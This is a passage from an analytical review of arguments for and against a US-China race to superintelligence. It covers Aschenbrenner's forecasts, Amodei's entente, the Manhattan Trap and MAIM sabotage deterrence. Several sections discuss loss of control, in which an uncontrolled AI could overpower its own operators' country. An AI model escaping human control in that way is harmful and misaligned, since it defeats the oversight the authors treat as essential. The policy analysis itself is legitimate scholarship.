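More recent models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster would slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the disaster doesn't affect either side's decision. If a rival will build the AI anyway, holding back doesn't remove the danger, so each side compares only winning with losing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose any speed from a complete pause to a sprint and change it at any time. When the danger is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and firms that are level on safety can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. *Prizes,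 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that high risk rules out perpetual racing, and that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The second result is nearly the reverse of the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. Whether fear slows a race seems to depend on whether each side expects its own restraint to change what the other does.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that those who fall behind will give up.

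### The German bomb and the missile gap

All these models assume that somebody else is racing. In two famous cases, the United States began a crash programme against a rival that was doing much less than Americans feared. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay meant to warn people working on AI, describes both, drawing mainly on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation think tank. It also covers a smaller case, the "bomber gap" of the 1950s.

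| Feared lead | What Americans believed | What their rival had |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany might build it first | No full-scale programme, after a decision in June 1942 |
| Soviet long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1961 | Several hundred | Four, against about 40 American ones |

German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and in 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, eventually cost 0.4% of national output a year. But Hitler had decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the work would have taken materials and labour from other weapons. The Americans achieved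 their first chain reaction six months after Hitler's decision. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

The project also involved the trade-off between speed and safety in the 2013 model. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was unlikely, but some of them worried until the first test was over.

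The German case shows that a country can keep racing for years after its only feared rival has dropped out. It doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to be afraid in 1939, because they couldn't know what Hitler would decide three years later, and staying out would have been disastrous if he had decided to pursue the bomb. The essay's estimate that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade is a guess about what would have happened without it. More clearly, the project gave the Americans a nuclear monopoly, which lasted until August 1949 and which Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to end.

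In the missile case, the Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected it to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By Ellsberg's account, a secret estimate in 1961 put the number at four. Khrushchev's bluff backfired because the Americans built faster instead of backing down, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles.

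Ellsberg had assumed that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest. He concluded that it was not, because it could have built many more than four missiles in those years. The small number doesn't prove that the Soviet Union wasn't competing, though. It had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the first successful American test, and it began a large build-up in the 1960s. The missile counts don't show whether the rapid American build-up provoked the Soviet one.

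We also can't use these cases to estimate how often a feared race turns out to be imaginary, because they were chosen for the essay as examples of mistaken races. The essay also mentions an error in the opposite direction. American officials expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets built one in four years.

### The risks of calling it a race

In the conference paper *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a danger separate from that of an actual race. They were writing as China announced ambitions to lead the world in AI and companies competed for a small number of skilled researchers. They warned that such talk could reduce care over safety and governance and increase the risk of conflict.

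The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* shows how talk alone could cause the first of these, if we apply it to what a leader believes instead of what is true. A leader that is really 0.5 ahead of its rival, with enmity at 0.5, can choose complete safety. If alarming reports persuade it that the gap is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster, even if its rival isn't trying to catch up. Language that makes the rival seem more hostile has a similar effect, because it raises *e*. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked what AI researchers could do about this and explored ways of describing AI development that would encourage countries to work together.

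## The 2024 argument that America must reach superintelligence first

Six years after Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned against describing AI as a race, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for treating it as one. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called it eye-opening but warned that he relied on a lot of speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if others came to share his expectations.

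Most of the argument about China is in one chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail". Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but there are six:

1. Superintelligence is near. AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and superintelligence would follow by about 2030.
2. Superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage.
3. China can compete, even though it was behind in 2024.
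4. A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
5. A comfortable American lead would buy time to make superintelligence safe.
6. Without that lead, no reliable agreement to slow down is available.

The United States can't simply stop pursuing superintelligence if China could get there first and its victory would be both lasting and terrible. Matching China isn't enough either if only a long lead leaves time for safety and no treaty can replace that lead. The short timeline makes all of this urgent.

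### Why Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027

He used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to the AI Futures Project's SAR. He expected that system to also do nearly every other job that people can do remotely.

In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated how much "effective compute" companies would put into their models, meaning the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra had combined the same inputs but compared them with estimates for the brain, whereas he compared them with the growth that had produced earlier OpenAI models.

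| Increase in | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Effective compute | 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times |

His best guess for the second period was a 100,000-fold increase, about as large as the earlier one. Training computation and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing about tenfold every two years. If both kept doing so, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, or roughly 100,000-fold in the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

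Aschenbrenner expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested several versions of GPT-4 on tasks that a model must do by itself. The basic model succeeded at 5% of them, the version OpenAI released at 20%, and a version with better training and tools at nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought the chatbots of 2024 could reason usefully for only the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, and that they would be more like colleagues if they could keep going for months.

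The weakest step in the argument is from these figures to the claim that AI could do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and expected another jump of the same size to produce a model as able as someone with a PhD, or more so. He admitted that the comparison was flawed. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and the calculation doesn't establish how much of it an automated researcher would need.

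Aschenbrenner also saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall because companies would run out of text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public archive of the web contains only about 30 trillion once simple duplicates are removed. Academic work suggested that reusing the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Still, he guessed that companies would find ways for models to learn more from less text. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the assumptions behind the 2027 date needed much more scrutiny.

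### From an automated researcher to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner calculated in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumed they would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster, because their experiments would have to share a limited number of chips. That would still fit a decade of progress, another 100,000-fold gain, into one year.

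He considered the shortage of chips the most important obstacle, but argued that automated researchers could work around it by choosing their experiments better, running many of them on small models and avoiding bugs. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding mistakes and running only informative experiments could save two-thirds to nine-tenths of the computation on most projects. He acknowledged that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay the tenfold speed-up until 2028.

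The objection he found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, so if extra research effort speeds up progress so much, why don't they contribute more to the leading companies' models? The reason may be that academics have few chips, but if so, millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might also add less than he expected.

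### What a lead would be worth in war

Aschenbrenner's main military example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours.

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | More than 3,000 |

He attributed this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two to three years would match the gap he saw in the Gulf.

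By the same arithmetic, though, a two-month lead is worth only 20 months of military technology, and a gap that small rarely decides a war. Aschenbrenner therefore needed a separate argument for his claim that a lead of months could be decisive. He suggested that in a fast takeoff, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it, which might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon.

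The Gulf War is weaker support for his argument than it seems from the casualty figures alone. The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology produced such lopsided losses only because the Iraqis were also much less skilled. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed only to drive it out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

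Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He pointed to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. But if China launched 500 nuclear warheads, a 99% success rate would still let five through. Factories would also have to build the drones and interceptors, so his argument depends on industry speeding up as well as research.

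### Why he thought China could compete

Aschenbrenner thought that China's best models in 2024 were comparable only to those of second-tier American companies, and that many borrowed heavily from published American work. But he argued that this could change once the Chinese government took AGI seriously. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

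American export controls stop China from buying the best chips, but Aschenbrenner thought the ones it could make would be good enough. Chinese manufacturers had shown they could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Huawei's version delivered perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He admitted that nobody knew how many China could produce.

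He also thought higher manufacturing costs would matter less than they appear to, because Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make. Suppose manufacturing accounts for a fifth of a chip's price, and chips for 55% of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing costs tripled and nothing else changed, the data centre would cost only about 22% more.

Electricity might be harder to find than chips. He expected the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total, while American capacity had hardly grown.

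That left algorithms, where he expected American companies to be well ahead. He thought their advantage might soon be as useful as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that China could overcome it by stealing the algorithms.

### Security at the AI companies

An AI company has two things worth stealing: its models' weights and the algorithmic secrets behind them. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argued that protecting the secrets was more urgent. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, but that researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI, and that someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call.

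By his account, thousands of people had access to these secrets, companies did almost no background checks, and researchers talked about their work at parties. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the companies, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would be needed to keep out North Korea. A Google employee had copied AI code into the Notes app on his laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account without Google noticing at first.

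The Google case shows that theft was easy, but not how much China had obtained. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier companies as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner predicted that companies would leak key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is difficult to score because anyone who stole the breakthroughs would want to keep the theft secret.

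He wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in sealed government-standard rooms, strict vetting and regular attempts by the National Security Agency to break in. He expected companies to complain that this would slow them down. He replied that a country is better off working at 90% of full speed and keeping its secrets, because it would have no lead if they were all stolen.

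Aschenbrenner took his precedent from the Manhattan Project. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite secret. German physicists mismeasured graphite and, with no other results to check against, chose heavy water for their reactor instead. Aschenbrenner believed this doomed the German bomb, but Germany's decision in 1942 not to fund a full-scale programme probably mattered at least as much.

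His fear of Chinese competition therefore depends heavily on poor American security. He expected the United States to have a reasonably comfortable lead if the companies could protect their algorithms. This makes his argument a stronger case for spending on security than for building AI as fast as possible.

### Why a Chinese victory would be worse

Past dictators have had to worry about coups, popular revolts and disloyal officials. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could remove nearly all of these threats. A ruler could have an army and police force of perfectly obedient robots, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. The Communist Party might then stay in power permanently and impose its rule on other countries.

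He cited the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and the threats against Taiwan. He admitted that he didn't know what China's leaders intended and that they might behave responsibly abroad. His moral argument allows for American values being wrong. He said he believed in democracy because he didn't know which values were right, and a free society can notice its mistakes and change course.

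This premise combines a moral judgement with a prediction about how each government would use the same power. His own account gives a reason to doubt the prediction about the United States. He trusts American courts, elections and military officers to restrain the government, and mentions generals who refuse illegal orders. A robot army that obeys every command would remove the restraint those generals provide, in the United States as well as in China.

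### Time for safety, and the trouble with treaties

Aschenbrenner thought the United States might need to pause for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to check that it could still control its AI systems. If it had a two-year lead, it could do this and still be 18 months ahead. But he expected it to press on regardless of the danger if its lead were only two months, because pausing would leave it four months behind.

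This matches the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead, although some later models give the opposite result when the two sides are very hostile. However, a lead only allows caution and does not guarantee it. Aschenbrenner recognised that American companies competing with one another might use up the extra time without making anything safer, which was one of his reasons for wanting the government to take charge.

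He called an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking the agreement for a few months, and that every government would know this. He contrasted this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither could gain much from cheating, because a few hundred extra weapons would not have protected it from retaliation. If both had disarmed completely, the first to rebuild would have dominated the other.

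Given this comparison, his case against treaties depends on the claim that a country could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for only months. If it took years, inspectors would have more time to notice and other countries would have more time to respond.

Aschenbrenner expected a deal to become possible once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thought a country about to fall behind for good would be strongly tempted to strike the leader's data centres at the last minute, and he hoped an early offer would prevent this. But China would have little means of enforcing the American promise afterwards, so it might be reluctant to wait for the offer.

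### The government project

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He believed that only the government could keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should personally control such a powerful weapon.

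Aschenbrenner thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He didn't expect Washington to nationalise them outright. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. He wanted less secrecy than the Manhattan Project, which had been kept even from the vice president, so he suggested that the Senate confirm the officials in charge.

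He based his prediction on how governments had behaved in earlier emergencies. In early 1940 American officials gave Fermi only $6,000 for his work on chain reactions, but they launched a full-scale bomb programme at the end of 1941. In March 2020 the United States went from playing down Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress approved spending of more than 10% of national output. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI to have a similar effect.

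Aschenbrenner said his main claim was a prediction rather than a recommendation. But he also called the project the only sane option, and *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, concluded that he "both calls for and expects" it. The distinction matters because a government may well take over a technology and handle it badly. Aschenbrenner was not confident that officials would be competent, but he was confident that start-ups would be worse.

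### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, held a similar view of American leadership, but he devoted most of *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, to the good that AI could do. He thought "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Arena Magazine, in *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, summarised his hopes as a century of scientific progress in a decade or so and perhaps the long-term dominance of Western democracies.

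Amodei called his plan for the last of these an "entente". Democracies would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to any country that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to take the offer than to keep competing. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejected this strategy as contrary to American security interests. His was one of several replies that questioned whether anyone could win such a race.

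In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought DeepSeek had followed the normal trend of falling costs. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and he thought building it would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips, but he doubted they could move millions.

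If China got millions of chips, Amodei expected both countries to have powerful AI. He feared that China would then pull ahead, because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI for at least a while. He was unsure whether this would last, but he thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI.

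The two men disagreed about what holds China back. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese chips were good enough and that stolen algorithms would supply whatever else China needed, while Amodei thought access to chips would mainly decide the outcome. If Aschenbrenner was right, export controls would not stop China from taking its best route, which was to steal algorithms.

They also disagreed about the government's role and what to do with a lead. Amodei asked the government to control exports but left companies such as his own to build the AI. Aschenbrenner would have left China's political system alone in exchange for safety rules, while Amodei hoped his coalition would help democracy spread. Beijing would probably find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept. Safety is central to Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, but in these two essays Amodei valued the lead mainly for the power it would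 give democracies. In 2026 he gave more attention to slowing down.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea in its November 2024 annual report. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's.

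It proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide the money for them. It also proposed that the defence secretary give the equipment those companies needed the highest priority rating, so that suppliers would fill those orders before others. This is closer to a large procurement programme than to the secret wartime laboratory it was named after. *America's Superintelligence Project* groups the recommendation with calls for the government to protect AI research from spies, although neither measure deals with security. The recommendation also has no safety conditions and no plan for what to do after winning.

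The Commission offered very little evidence for such a large proposal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the nearly 800-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the American programme. None showed that China had a comparable effort. Aschenbrenner had been more careful on this point. He thought the Chinese government had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he was warning about what it would do when it did.

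### Which premises need short timelines

Five of the six premises are empirical claims that evidence could in principle disprove, while the other, about a Chinese victory, is partly moral. Long timelines affect the premises in different ways.

| Premise | Kind of claim | If superintelligence is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is near | Empirical | False |
| 2. It gives a decisive military advantage | Empirical | Could still be true |
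| 3. China can compete | Empirical | More likely, because China has longer to develop its own chips |
| 4. A Chinese victory would be far worse | Moral, with predictions about both governments | Less certain, because both governments could change |
| 5. A comfortable lead buys time for safety | Empirical | Could still be true, but today's lead may not last until then |
| 6. No reliable agreement without that lead | Empirical | Weaker, because there is time to develop inspections |

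Long timelines leave the military premise intact, because it depends on how fast AI improves after it reaches human level, and a takeoff in 2050 could be as sudden as one in 2028. They mainly undermine the case for an emergency programme now, because a two-year lead in 2024 is weak evidence of who will be ahead in 2050, and the secrets Aschenbrenner wanted to protect would be obsolete by then.

Aschenbrenner saw that his forecast could fail in this way. He argued that companies were using up gains they could make only once. Spending on a single cluster could grow from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion, but not much further, and engineers could redesign chips specifically for AI only once. He expected progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s. He wrote that if AGI had not arrived within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

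## The 2025 objections to a national race

The critics who answered Aschenbrenner over the next year or so mostly did not dispute his dates. Some granted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argued that this made an American crash programme more dangerous. Others doubted that the advantage would be so large, that the United States could keep such a programme secure, or that China was racing at all.

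### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, used two assumptions from the argument for racing to argue against it. One is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman didn't defend either assumption, but tried to show that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to bring a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of losing democracy at home.

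The project risks war because a rival might attack before it is finished. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders could stop it only before it was built. Katzke and Futerman expect a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hacking, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting.

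They consider three reasons China might not interfere with an American project, and reject them all. China might not realise what was at stake, but then, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but its electricity use, construction sites and staff would reveal it. Or China might leave the project alone because it thought it could still win, but in a race that close the Americans would have no time for safety.

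The United States could still have a reason to race, however, even if China doesn't yet realise the stakes. Aschenbrenner thought Beijing would realise them later, so a head start would be valuable (though a project costing trillions of dollars might itself alert Beijing). A government might also be only partly convinced. If it saw a 20% chance of American domination, it might spend heavily on its own AI, yet not bomb a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Katzke and Futerman say little about rivals worried enough to compete but not to attack.

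Their assumptions imply that a loss of control would be severe, because an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if nobody controlled it. They also argue that the fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would make a loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the result coming and interfere, and the gains would spread abroad, so nobody would get a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is plausible mainly if AI improves extremely fast, probably by automating its own research. Safety researchers would then have very little time, and a method that controlled one system might fail on a much stronger one. Competition would also move people and chips from safety work to making the AI more capable.

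This argument shows that the risk is higher in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, but not that it is high. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on the probability of losing control, but then conclude that it is high. A president whose advisers put the risk at 0.1% in a slow takeoff could accept that a fast one was ten times as dangerous and still go ahead at 1%. The argument is therefore weak against a leader who thinks control is easy, but stronger against Aschenbrenner, who thought control hard enough to need a pause of perhaps six months.

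The danger to democracy counts against the premise that a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one. Whoever ran the American project would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman would want the AI to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders, but they doubt that a hurried and secret project would get this right. This danger narrows the difference between the two outcomes but doesn't remove it. If democracy had an even chance of surviving an American victory and almost no chance of surviving a Chinese one, someone who valued democracy and thought one of the two was inevitable would still choose the American victory.

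### A dilemma about trust

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, since that halves the risk.

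But the example leaves out the war they warn about. If going ahead also brought an independent 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%.

Aschenbrenner believed that no reliable agreement was available without a long American lead, because either side could gain so much by cheating. That describes a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, where each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has to be read with the column player's payoff first.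 Read the other way, it makes holding back the better choice even against a rival that races, and there is no dilemma.)

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect. But the figure is very sensitive to the payoffs. The first row below uses their payoffs, and each of the other rows changes one number.

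| Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for holding back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −30 | 79% |
| 11 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits a leader who thinks control is easy and expects no attack. The third row fits a leader who fears being at a rival's mercy much more than racing. So whether the two countries face a trust dilemma depends on what their leaders believe about the dangers, and those leaders may disagree with Katzke and Futerman.

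Checking compliance may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a treaty covering all AI would fail, because the same systems have military and civilian uses and inspectors would learn too many secrets. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which no economy yet depends on and which would need very large data centres that satellites can see. But companies also train their best commercial models in such data centres, and satellites can't show what the chips inside are computing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computation.

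### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) drew a different conclusion from the same fear of attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argued that a country trying to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage from its rivals, and that this threat could deter it from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

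They dispute the premise that a comfortable lead buys time for safety. If a lead provokes sabotage, the leader may not keep it long enough to use that time. They also offer an answer to Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties, since each side could enforce an agreement by threatening to disable the other's project.

Rivals would start with the least provocative methods and escalate if those failed, giving the target a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines whether each method would work.

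| Step on the ladder | Example | Problem raised by MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Interfering with a training run | Developers can go back to an earlier saved version |
| Overt cyberattack | Destroying hardware | The attack may reach only some of the chips before operators cut the power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres with missiles or drones | It may miss some sites, and it risks a war |
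| Broader hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Escalation could get out of control |

Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached.

MAIM differs from MAD, under which a country refrains from a nuclear attack because its victim could retaliate with devastating force. MAIM relies on preventing the project from succeeding, so a rival doesn't need to survive an attack or retaliate for one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argued that the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

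### Would anyone know when to strike?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, asked which step China would treat as its red line. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose the point where a large number of AI systems do research with no human involvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. Suppose AI does 50% of a company's research one year, 80% the next and 95% the year after. At 95% the company has not crossed the line, but it may be only weeks away.

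A key disagreement is over how long rivals would then have to react. Another critic, David Abecassis, thought a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would be too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years. They also argued that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold.

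Wildeford and Delaney used the same American policy to make the opposite point. Ambiguity can deter a saboteur as well as the country building superintelligence. If a serious cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, China might choose to risk American domination rather than sabotage an American project.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argued that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge. One difficulty is that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can improve a good deal once they give it better tools. Foreign spies would have to judge this from a distance. Hendrycks and his colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI pointed out that this is circular, because a rival needs the inspections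 to know when its threat applies. The rival could try to get inspections by threatening something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

Dispersed computing would make AI projects harder to detect and sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney thought developers might move data centres underground or split training between many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting it would take time and money away from the race. This is a good answer for 2025, but it depends on training methods that could change. A defender of MAIM, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted this and suggested that countries might agree to keep their computing centralised so that their projects stayed vulnerable. If projects became very resistant to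 sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic attack, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

### Delay may not be enough to deter

A government might still have reason to race even if a rival could wreck its project. If it stops, it certainly won't get superintelligence. If it carries on, it might succeed, and if a rival wrecks the project, it ends up in much the same position as if it had stopped. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND therefore doubted that the threat of attack would stop a determined government. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that carrying on does leave a government worse off than stopping, because it has to pay for protection and its defiance gives rivals grounds for harsher measures. Those measures could include war, however, so the threat can't become more effective without also becoming more dangerous.

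MIRI's other evidence comes from two tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. Such exercises can't show what real governments would do, and there were only two. Still, sabotage that only slows projects could weaken the case for a long lead. If it delayed the leader by eight months and its rival by two, a ten-month lead would shrink to four.

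The critics also questioned whether rivals would have such a strong motive for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney noted that in early 2025 China seemed only about six months behind, that it could probably steal American models, and that it might protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate against a country with superintelligence. Each point challenges the premise that the leader would gain a decisive military advantage. The defender of MAIM replied that six months could become a huge gap in ability during an intelligence recursion, which is Bostrom's argument about fast takeoffs, and that theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it reduces the leader's relative advantage.

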